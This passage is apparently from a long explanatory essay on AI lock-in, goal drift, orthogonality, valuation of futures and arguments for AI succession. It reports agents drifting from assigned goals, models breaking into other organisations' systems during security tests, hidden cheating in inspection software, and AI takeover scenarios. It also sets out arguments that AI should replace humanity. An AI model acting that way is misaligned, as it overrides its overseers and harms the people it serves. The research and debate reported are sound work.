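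MacAskill also estimates how likely it is that others would take humanity's place after extinction, a possibility Tarsney raises. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Otherwise, he gives about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Humanity's loss would be permanent even if another civilisation took its place.

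### Whether settlement could freeze a division of space

Power could also become permanent without a single ruler. Suppose several groups settle different star systems. An invader would have to carry its forces across light years and use a great deal of fuel to stop, while the defenders could draw on the energy of a whole star. If defence were much easier than attack, and stayed so after technology stopped improving, each group could keep what it first settled. Groups might trade or give away some of their stars, but MacAskill points out that the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Launching probes to settle other star systems would take very little of the Sun's energy, so whoever was most powerful when this became possible could settle much of the reachable universe and hold it indefinitely.

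But distance doesn't always favour the defender, because a missile doesn't need to stop when it arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, one kilogram carries as much energy as about 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. Fired from 100 light years away, it would arrive only about a year after the light from its launch. So a group might be able to destroy a neighbour's planets even if it could not capture them. The defenders could spread out into many small habitats, but peace might then depend on the threat of retaliation rather than on strong defences.

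Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone developed weapons that could overcome them. An initial division of space is therefore safe only once there are no weapons left to invent that could overcome its defences. Even strong borders would not prevent change inside them through revolt, persuasion or a gradual shift in values.

If defenders had the advantage, settlers who broke away from a central government would be protected too. A regime that wanted to control everything would therefore have to prevent unauthorised departures, or reach the available stars first with settlers who shared its values. It could not supervise those settlers closely afterwards, because a message takes up to about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Each expedition would need an exact copy of the regime's values and agreed rules for settling any differences that developed.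 Once the expansion of space had cut groups of galaxies off from each other, an institution that controlled a whole group would never meet an outsider again.

### If competition leaves nobody in charge

Perhaps nobody will control the future. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win conflicts over territory. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and suffered more disease. Most people would probably not have chosen that life for humanity, but those who refused it gradually lost their land.

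Digital minds could evolve much faster than biological ones because they would be easy to copy and modify. If the most productive ones spread, they might lose every trait that didn't help them work. In an extreme case that Bostrom describes, those traits include consciousness. In space, groups that used all their resources to reproduce and claim more territory might displace any group that wanted to do something else.

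A future shaped by competition could be as permanent as a dictatorship. Once technology stopped improving, a more competitive way of life might never emerge to replace the dominant one. People who had lost their influence through gradual disempowerment would have no ruler to overthrow, and any group that tried to live differently would fall behind the rest.

Assadi identifies three safeguards: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a group ignore its competitors. If a future without any of these is bound to be evolutionary, then

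P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Someone who thinks each safeguard has an even chance of working if the previous ones fail must put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To lower that minimum to 1%, they would have to give each safeguard a nearly 80% chance. These figures apply only if humanity avoids extinction and an AI takeover. Assadi argues only that dismissing the possibility requires a lot of confidence about the distant future, and doesn't defend a particular estimate.

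The safeguards have their own dangers. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a world government could become a very stable tyranny, because its leaders would see no better society elsewhere and could stagnate without falling behind. Treaties might be safer. MacAskill suggests two countries could agree to build all their military and police AI to enforce a treaty between them, but each would need to know that the other had not tampered with the system.

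A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it could be to detect hidden cheating in software. Entrants had to write a nuclear inspection program that looked honest but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

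Competition might also select less strongly between values than Assadi's examples suggest. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably weaken their economies. Assadi replies that countries can afford such choices because they are wealthy today, and that population growth might eventually use up the surplus. Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems can be equally capable whatever their ultimate goals, in which case no set of values would have much advantage over another. A group that loved art could expand as fast as one that cared only about expansion and turn to art later, provided it was patient enough to wait and could eventually defend its territory.

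### Whether learning systems can keep their values fixed

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) argues that cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it still "rots". One reply is that cities and firms consist of people who age, disagree and leave, and nobody can restore them to how they were on their first day. An institution made up of AI systems could be restored in this way, though a mind returned to its original state might understand less and less about the world it had to judge.

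The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a more general objection, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs from an interview. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, even as it rewrote itself. The software could also store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could be sure what the complete system would do.

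If Yampolskiy is right, humans can't be certain of controlling AI for ever, and an AI regime can't be certain of controlling itself. But lock-in doesn't require certainty, because a regime can survive many errors if it corrects each one before it spreads.

As with the stored file, this works only if the errors are independent. Suppose five judges each decide wrongly 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five are copies of one mind and share a flaw in how they reason, they will make the same mistakes, and the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. Giving each copy the evidence in a different order might not help. A regime could ban the arguments that mislead its judges only if it could recognise them.

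Today's AI agents do drift from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal under direct pressure to abandon it, but many drifted when the researchers gave them the records of weaker agents that had already drifted. This is a risk for the plan to restart an untouched mind, because someone has to tell that mind what has happened since its last use, and if its informants have drifted, it may drift too.

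*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model fell into a destructive loop in some runs and rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's working memory was.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes drift in which an agent loses its goal altogether from drift in which it keeps the goal but loses track of what the goal refers to. An AI that perfectly stored the words "protect democracy" could still become confused about which institutions are democratic.

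These experiments give little indication of what AGI could do. The agents were early systems, nobody had designed them to keep their goals for millions of years, and the tests were extremely short compared with that timescale. The experiments do show that reliable storage and high capability are not enough to prevent goal drift.

Human values could drift even without AI. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, argues that cultural change could make our biological descendants very different from us. He also questions whether all our influence has to come early. People might have a long period in which to respond to what AI systems do and reward good behaviour, which would make early mistakes easier to correct, provided that people still had something to reward AI with.

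### Kinds of lock-in that people might welcome

Many people would gladly make some things permanent, such as basic human rights, a ban on slavery, or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Some permanence may even be necessary to keep the future open, because a rule that nobody may impose their values for ever would achieve little if the next government could repeal it.

Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to enforce such a rule could impose its own values instead. Even an authority with good intentions could make lasting mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, says that AI could help the constitution of a world government last for an extremely long time, and that any mistakes in it might last just as long. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses risks making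 errors permanent before anyone can recognize them.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest closing off every route to change except those that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. This would protect a ban on slavery, for example, from coups and accidents while allowing people to improve it. But it could be difficult to decide what to leave open. If the ban's meaning were fixed today, it might protect only humans, even if digital minds later turned out to have feelings. Letting later generations reinterpret the ban would allow them to extend it to digital minds, but also to weaken it.

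Enforcement raises a similar problem, because lock-in might depend on AI systems that an institution could copy, test under stress and reset at will. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that treating human minds this way would be seriously wrong, and that AI systems might also matter morally. If they do, an institution might be enslaving the AI systems it uses to enforce a ban on slavery.

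## How much value would be lost under an AI with other values

On the pessimistic view, the future would lose almost all its value if an AI took permanent control, even if the AI had nothing against us. This view assumes that an AI can be extremely intelligent and still pursue a goal we would find worthless, and that a future lacking even one of the things people care about may be worth very little. If either assumption is false, a future run by AI might still contain a good deal of value.

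### Whether intelligence leads to good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the idea to David Hume's argument that reason serves our desires and can't supply them. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world, including us, into paperclips. The thesis is only that such an AI is possible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

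The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a superintelligence would be better than us at nearly everything, including ethical reasoning, so it should realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and choose a better goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI needs some standard for comparing goals, and the only standard it has is its current goal. If it considered switching to protecting ecosystems, it would judge the switch by whether it would lead to more paperclips, and would usually reject it. It could understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and still have no reason to follow them.

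In some cases, though, an AI would have reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maker and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. Changing its goal is then the best way to get paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, treats such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is possible in any environment. These cases don't refute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. They also offer little comfort, since the AI changes its goal under threat rather than because the new goal is better.

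Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, have a stronger objection, which is that any sufficiently intelligent mind might discover the moral truth and act on it. Häggström points out that this would happen only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them is enough to make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Someone who gave each condition a 50% chance, given that the ones before it hold, would put the chance of all three at 12.5%. Most of the risk from a superintelligence with bad goals would then remain.

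Even a perfectly moral AI might not preserve humanity. Bostrom considers the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. Such an AI would then turn all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and that would not be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe goes to producing pleasure while humans and animals keep the Milky Way.

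Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, but the systems that companies build learn from human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that large language models absorb human values from this writing because they generate text by repeatedly choosing a plausible continuation. A model asked to design a paperclip factory won't suggest using people as raw material, since almost nothing in human writing makes that a plausible step. Heylighen adds that a mind with a single goal and no sense of what is relevant would never finish planning, because it would have to consider endless possible obstacles, from termites to sunspots, and endless ways to remove each one.

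This is a good reason to doubt that future AI will resemble the paperclip maker. But an AI could be dangerous without considering every obstacle. People pursue power using rough judgement, and an AI could do the same. A model can also describe human values accurately without acting on them. Companies now train models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can teach them behaviour that most human writers would discourage. The Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems during security tests had learned from human writing too. Learning from human writing may well give AI systems some human values, but it is unclear how many would last or how much weight they would have against other goals.

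### Whether an almost-right future would be worth much

Even an AI that had learned most human values might produce a bad future if it lacked the rest. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile in this way. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's online reference, compares the problem to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. An AI with all our values except the love of novelty, for example, might fill the universe with individuals who repeat one ideal experience for ever. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* singles out sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value.

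*Losing the Future*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies this to superintelligence. It describes a region of space where machines collect the energy of every star and nobody is happy about it. It argues that a feature of human minds will be common in the distant future only if something wants it there. The chess computer Deep Blue didn't need to feel pleasure or pain to play well, and a superintelligence might not need consciousness to run a civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence has well below a 50% chance of valuing consciousness, and an even lower chance of valuing happy experiences. They would regard even galaxies full of tiny minds in constant, identical bliss as a tragedy compared with a future of full and varied lives.

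How much value would be lost depends heavily on how the parts of a good future combine. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, suggests that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02, because multiplying by the one very low score makes the total small.

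A phone number works like the product, because one wrong digit makes it useless. A photograph works more like the average, since you can still recognise your friend if a tenth of it is missing. Human lives seem to be in between. Severe depression can ruin a life that is otherwise going well, but a life without music can still be very good. So it is plausible that value is fragile to the loss of a few essentials, above all consciousness, but less plausible that it is fragile to the loss of any one detail of what people enjoy.

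Progress in AI has also weakened one reason for expecting an AI to miss part of what humans value. Describing a face well enough for someone to draw it accurately is very hard, yet AI systems have learned from examples to produce convincing faces. They might learn what makes a life go well in the same way. Those who think value is fragile reply that the main difficulty is getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them.

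Some qualities we value might also develop because they are useful. An AI that always did the same thing would never invent anything, so it would need something like curiosity. But it would need this only until it had found the best way to achieve its goal, whereas people want variety even when it serves no other purpose. Small errors in an AI's values do the most damage when it pursues one objective as far as possible. An AI with several competing aims, or one that shared power with others, might leave more room for things it didn't value.

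### If humans keep one star

If an AI took control of all 10²⁰ or so stars in Bostrom's 2014 estimate but let humanity survive and keep the Sun, humans would be permanently disempowered, though perhaps very comfortable. An AI that cared about us even slightly might choose this, since it would give up almost nothing. People would probably spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took few resources. But needing to give up very little isn't enough by itself to make an AI spare us. The Earth receives about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of a $200 billion fortune is $100, and billionaires don't give $100 to everyone who needs it.

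Under linear valuation, one star out of 10²⁰ is worth 10⁻²⁰ of the whole, assuming that the AI does nothing valuable with the rest. Losing everything else would be almost exactly as bad as extinction. Bounded valuation can give a completely different answer. A simple formula for it is

V(x) = x/(x + k)

Here x is the number of stars that people put to good use, and k is the number needed to reach half of the maximum value, which is 1. If k is 0.1, one star gives

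V(1) = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91

All 10²⁰ stars would give a value of almost exactly 1. Humanity would therefore keep about 91% of the value with one star, and the other stars together would add only 9%.

| Valuation | Value of one star as a share of the value of 10²⁰ |
|---|---|
| Bounded, k = 0.1 stars | 91% |
| Bounded, k = 1 star | 50% |
| Bounded, k = 1,000 stars | 0.1% |
| Bounded, k = 100 billion stars, roughly one galaxy | One in 100 billion |
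| Linear | 10⁻²⁰ |

A ceiling on value therefore makes permanent disempowerment acceptable only if the ceiling is low enough for a single star to bring us close to it. On the assumptions in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, one star could run 10²⁵ human-like minds at once. But if people had only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would achieve just five billionths of the maximum with a k of 0.1. For a flourishing Earth to achieve at least half of what matters, k must be no more than about one two-billionth of a star.

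The choice of valuation can reverse practical decisions. A cautious plan for developing AI might have a 10% chance of leaving humans in charge of everything, a 70% chance of leaving them one star, and a 20% chance of killing everyone. An ambitious plan might have chances of 30%, 30% and 40% of the same outcomes. Under linear valuation the ambitious plan is three times as good, because only the chance of keeping everything makes a noticeable difference. With a k of 0.1, the cautious plan is better, with an expected value of 0.74 against 0.57.

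Someone whose valuation has a low ceiling might welcome permanent disempowerment if it came with a guaranteed star. They would value that guarantee at 0.91, compared with 0.80 for a gamble with an 80% chance of keeping everything and a 20% chance of extinction. Under linear valuation, accepting the guarantee would be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition. Neither calculation counts the loss of self-government, which might be serious however many stars people kept.

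### Whether value has a ceiling

Linear valuation fits Bostrom's assumption that the value of lives adds up, but it can justify extreme gambles. MacAskill describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live at any one time, all free and wonderfully happy, with no wars and a restored natural world. Suppose we could either have this utopia for certain around one star, or take a 1 in 100,000 chance of a nearly ideal future across the whole affectable universe, with extinction otherwise. Linear valuation strongly favours the gamble, a conclusion most people would find hard to accept.

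A ceiling on the value of the whole universe may make no practical difference, because there may be vast numbers of civilisations beyond our reach. Humanity could then add only a little to the total, and over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line. In the formula above, if others already put 10³⁰ stars to good use, one more star would again add only about 10⁻²⁰ of what another 10²⁰ would add.

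The ceiling must therefore apply to humanity's own contribution. Such a view can favour an action that makes the universe as a whole likely to be worse, because it ignores what exists elsewhere. It also needs a way to combine good and bad things. Suppose good and bad have separate ceilings, and a civilisation uses 10²² stars well except for one, which it fills with equally intense suffering. With a k of 0.1, the good stars are worth almost 1 and the bad one subtracts 0.91. The total is only 0.09, even though almost everyone in that civilisation has an excellent life.

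We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula. Adding a single happy star to a future in which happiness exactly balances a million galaxies of misery would then raise its score to 0.91. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it strange that such a small change could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. They conclude that the only bounded views on which a good future is easy to achieve are narrow and rather implausible. These are serious problems for bounded views, but the gambles we should take under linear valuation are at least as hard to accept.

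In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill develops a theory that puts another kind of limit on total value. On this theory, an experience adds less value the more similar experiences there are, so a world of varied and excellent lives can be better than one full of copies of the single best life. Total value is limited because there are only so many kinds of worthwhile experience. One star might still fall far short of that limit, because MacAskill assumes that each experience covers a tiny part of the range and that value rises almost in proportion to numbers until there are many similar experiences.

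Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that the theory is built to match its author's moral intuitions rather than independent facts. MacAskill accepts this description. Philosophers test most theories of value against intuitions, so the objection doesn't count against this one in particular, but it does mean that the theory isn't independent evidence of where the ceiling is.

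If we split our confidence evenly between linear valuation and bounded valuation with a k of 0.1, one star would be worth about 45% of the whole, and nearly all of that value would come from the bounded view. But this method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on both views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. MacAskill points out that, under this method, their discovery would have reduced the influence of linear valuation on smaller choices by the same factor, which seems absurd. The methods he finds more plausible give linear valuation more weight, though he draws no firm conclusion.

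### MacAskill's comparison of survival and quality

A future under human control could also fall far short of its potential. MacAskill breaks down the expected value of the future as

expected value ≈ S × F

S is the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value this century. Extinction and a typical AI takeover both count as failures. F is the average value of the future if we avoid such a failure, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which MacAskill defines as one better than 99.99% of possible futures, weighted by likelihood. As an illustration, he sets S at 80% and F at 10%.

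| | S × F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% × 10% | 8% | |
| Survival is certain | 100% × 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Every surviving future is the best feasible | 80% × 100% | 80% | 72 points |

Since 72 is 36 times 2, lost quality is 36 times the larger problem. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all existential risk this century. In general, the ratio between the two problems is

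S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]

If S is 95% and F is 5%, the ratio is 361, and it is more than 1 whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill notes in a reply on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* that if F is 10%, lost quality is the larger problem as long as existential risk is below 90%. But the argument weakens as the risk rises. With the same F and a risk of 70%, the ratio is only about 4.

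MacAskill and Moorhouse think F is low for several reasons. Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, subjugated women or done something comparably bad, often without noticing that it was wrong. Today, people keep tens of billions of farm animals a year in miserable conditions. A rich and contented civilisation could make similar mistakes, such as treating digital minds as property or giving them so many votes that human values disappeared.

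If value increases in proportion to the resources used, the target is narrower still, because a nearly ideal civilisation would have to use most of the affectable universe and use it in almost the best possible way. A civilisation that settled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The best uses of resources may also be far better than ordinary good ones. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

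If value is a product of factors, high scores are rare. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, and only one in a thousand scores more than about 0.48. But people can achieve a rare outcome if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. F could therefore be high if future people cared about finding the best outcome and could agree or compromise on what it was. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this would happen by default.

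*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this reasoning proves too much. With hundreds of factors, the average future might score below 10⁻²⁰, and almost any effort to improve quality would seem more important than survival. In the simple model, 67 factors would be enough to produce a score that low. However, MacAskill compares futures with the best feasible one, not with a perfect score. With 67 factors, the best feasible future would also score very low, and the average would be roughly 0.3% of it. If S were 80%, lost quality would still be more than a thousand times as large a problem as failing to survive. The answer therefore depends heavily on how many independent things have to go right.

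The size of a problem is also a poor guide to how much we can do about it. If the same effort could remove 1% of existential risk but less than 1/36 of 1% of the lost quality, working on survival would do more good. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position. One company can pay for safety research, but rules for settling space might need many governments to agree. It is also hard to know what would help. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that a space treaty signed now might be worse than one we could write later with the help of superintelligence.

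The comparison also depends on whether value has a low ceiling. If a good civilisation around one star achieves 91% of the value that is possible, F could be around 91% for any future in which people live well. If S is 80%, survival would then be the larger problem by a factor of about 2.5.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

The worst outcome considered so far is a future with no value, but a future full of suffering would be worse. Risks of suffering on a far larger scale than anything in Earth's history are called s-risks. An AI might simulate vast numbers of conscious beings in its research, or run a workforce of digital minds without regard for how they felt. Rival powers might also create suffering on purpose to carry out a threat.

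An AI that cared nothing about minds would not want to hurt them, so any suffering would be a by-product. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that consciousness is inefficient, most takeovers would leave space empty rather than miserable. But even a small chance of misery can change how a takeover compares with extinction. Suppose a takeover has a 90% chance of leaving nothing of value, a 9% chance of leaving humans one star, and a 1% chance of producing the worst feasible future. In the table, k is 0.1 for the bounded views, and the values for the worst future come from one of MacAskill's examples.

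| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans keep one star | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Expected value of a takeover | −0.01 | +0.07 | −100 |

Extinction is therefore better than a takeover under linear valuation, but worse if both good and bad have limits. If only good has a limit, the 1% chance of disaster outweighs everything else. Many people find this last view natural, because it seems a terrible future could always be twice as terrible, while extra happiness might eventually add little. But it could also make extinction seem better than a future under human control, if that future had even a small risk of enormous suffering.

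Aliens might affect the ranking too. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell point out that an AI spreading worthless structures through space would displace some of the aliens who might otherwise settle there. MacAskill puts the chance that aliens would come if humanity died out at 50%. If their civilisation would be worth 10% of the best feasible future, extinction would leave an expected value of 5%, while a takeover that kept them out of the whole region would leave nothing. If alien civilisations tended to be cruel, keeping them out would be an improvement.

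Negative outcomes also change the comparison between survival and quality. If the whole 20% risk came from AI takeovers with an average value of −10%, preventing them would gain 4 points instead of 2, and lost quality would be 18 times as large a problem as the risk to survival, rather than 36 times. F could also be negative if humans spread something like factory farming through space, in which case raising the chance of survival would do harm. MacAskill assumes that F is positive. He gives suffering roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness, but expects future civilisations to miss opportunities for good more often than they create suffering. He also thinks it is hard to find effective ways to reduce s-risks. He therefore suspects that working to achieve good outcomes is usually more important than working to prevent terrible ones, though he is far from certain.

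## Whether AI successors would be a loss at all

MacAskill thinks a typical AI takeover would lead to a future of almost no value. He would be wrong if the AIs that replaced us lived well or did things worth doing. An AI successor is an AI, or a civilisation of AIs, that people regard as humanity's heir rather than its tool. Successionists, who would welcome one, disagree about why it would be good and which AIs would deserve the role.

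### Succession as the next stage of evolution

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined intelligent machines as our descendants, carrying on human culture without the limits of human biology. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than resist it. Both see AI as the next step in a process that has often replaced one form of life with a more capable one.

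In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over to it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, though Musk didn't say whether humans would survive alongside them. Teslo notes that Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight the successionism of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. "The Silicon Man", an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that Teslo also describes, proposes that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose.

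People who compare humanity to a bootloader for AI assume that building AI is our purpose, which is what they need to prove. A bootloader has a purpose because a programmer gave it one, but nobody designed humans to build AI. Evolution doesn't reliably favour what is good, either. Early farmers, for example, displaced hunter-gatherers even though the farmers were hungrier and sicker. Even if some kind of succession were inevitable, we might still be able to influence which AIs came after us.

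Few people seem to hold this view. In November 2026, after living in San Francisco for three weeks, Teslo wrote that she had overheard people there say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. But she thinks most people in the city's AI circles want humanity to survive. Torres calls the wider movement tiny but very influential. These are impressions, not survey results, and they depend on how the view is defined. Torres, for example, counts Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander as "pro-extinctionist", although both want to stop AI from killing everyone.

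### Making way for better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, bases his case on welfare. He assumes that we will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. His argument then has four steps:

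1. We should make life much better for those who come after us if the sacrifice is fairly small, even if this changes who will exist.
2. Artificial beings could live much better lives than humans while using fewer resources.
3. Resources that sustain humans can't also sustain artificial beings.
4. Once we can build such beings, we should therefore let the human race die out and leave our resources to them.

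If an artificial life were twice as good as a human one and needed a tenth of the resources, the same resources would produce 20 times as much welfare. Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humans. Each generation could instead have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this the good and decent thing to do, but does not say that refusing would be wrong.

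Shiller supports the first step by comparing it with climate change. Most people think it is wrong to warm the planet for our own gain, even though many of the victims will owe their existence to that choice. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a future with less welfare over one with more. He concludes that if we must not choose the worse future for a small gain, we should also choose the better one if that takes a small sacrifice.

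One objection to replacing humans with artificial beings is that human imperfections give life depth. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever imperfections are good for us, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks this would be harder than starting afresh, because our bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair, and improved humans would still need food and land. A third objection is that humans add valuable diversity. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that a small human community could remain.

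Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* makes the more modest argument that artificial offspring could give our own lives more meaning, partly by ensuring that human-like lives continue after we die. That would be a reason to create AI heirs but not to let them replace us, since human descendants could carry on too.

Daniel Faggella, host of the podcast The Trajectory, calls an AI a "worthy successor" if we would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He thinks such an AI would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers, so defeating us would not be enough. Carlsmith, a guest on the podcast, suggested a different kind of successor, a wiser civilisation that used AI to think more clearly about what is good.

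### Whether unaligned AIs would be worth less than humans

Shiller imagines successors that people deliberately design to live well. AIs we failed to align might be very different. But Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to think they would be worth less than AIs that shared our preferences. Utilitarians count happiness or satisfied preferences equally, whoever has them. An AI's desire for a paperclip may be no more arbitrary than a person's desire for a luxury watch, and a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might enjoy its work.

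Aligned AIs might still be better than unaligned ones if they were more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings, but Barnett doubts both. Many people believe that octopuses and humans are conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each line, it is probably not a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and aligned and unaligned AIs might process information in much the same way.

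Few humans are total utilitarians about creating conscious beings. People create other creatures mainly to use them, as with farm animals, and would probably spend most of their future wealth on themselves. Many would also rather preserve wild land than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. Barnett concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, though clearly good for people alive today.

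A critic commenting on his essay expects most of the value to come from those who deliberately try to do good, not from ordinary consumption. If they controlled only 5% of resources but produced 1,000 times as much value per unit as everyone else, they would produce about 98% of all value. An AI civilisation with nobody like them would then be worth only about 2% as much, even if all its members enjoyed their lives.

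Barnett's conclusion therefore requires AIs to be about as likely as humans to seek out what is best for everyone. He thinks they might be, because they learn moral concepts from human writing. As with Heylighen's similar argument, it is unclear how much of this influence would survive later training.

### Which AIs would be good successors

Christiano's 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable distinguishes an AI's own moral status from the value of what it wants. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later response, discusses the same distinction. A conscious AI that wanted only paperclips could suffer, so we should treat it kindly, but that would be no reason to give it control of the universe. An AI that felt nothing but wanted to fill the galaxies with happy people might be a much better successor. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter more for the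 long-run future than its experiences, and worries that compassionate people will confuse the two.

People who would welcome any AI successor often think of AIs as children. Christiano thinks comparing them to companies would be just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. Developers might make AIs that seem more human than humans do. Anyone who objected to giving such an AI power would look like a monster, whether or not the AI deserved sympathy.

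Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must lead to a future worth more than 90. He tentatively guesses that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, but says further thought could lower that estimate to zero or raise it above 90%. If the 25% guess is right, an average unaligned AI would fall far short of his standard, though some might meet it.

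An AI's origin might affect whether its replacing us would be a loss. Christiano starts from the golden rule and argues that if aliens had created us, we would want them to take our interests seriously. He then imagines a civilisation that simulates evolution until intelligent beings appear, and gives them control of the real world shortly before they would have built AI themselves. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and each might avoid a 10% risk of extinction from trying to build its own aligned AI.

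Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world without giving up their old one, so the creators would test the simulated beings and release only those who would have made the same offer. We might ourselves be the beings under test, in which case generosity could also be in our interest.

Christiano admits that the scheme is wildly impractical, and predicting how an alien civilisation would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. But the thought experiment gives a reason to care about how our successors came to exist. Beings that evolved much as we did, and would have treated us fairly, deserve our trust more than a system that a company trained to make money.

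Even if we could build a probably good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI, because people could still hand over control later, whereas a handover might be irreversible. Suppose a successor has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, while a future under human control is worth 50. Handing over now has an expected value of 60. If people kept control, found out which kind of successor it was and acted accordingly, the expected value would be

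0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80

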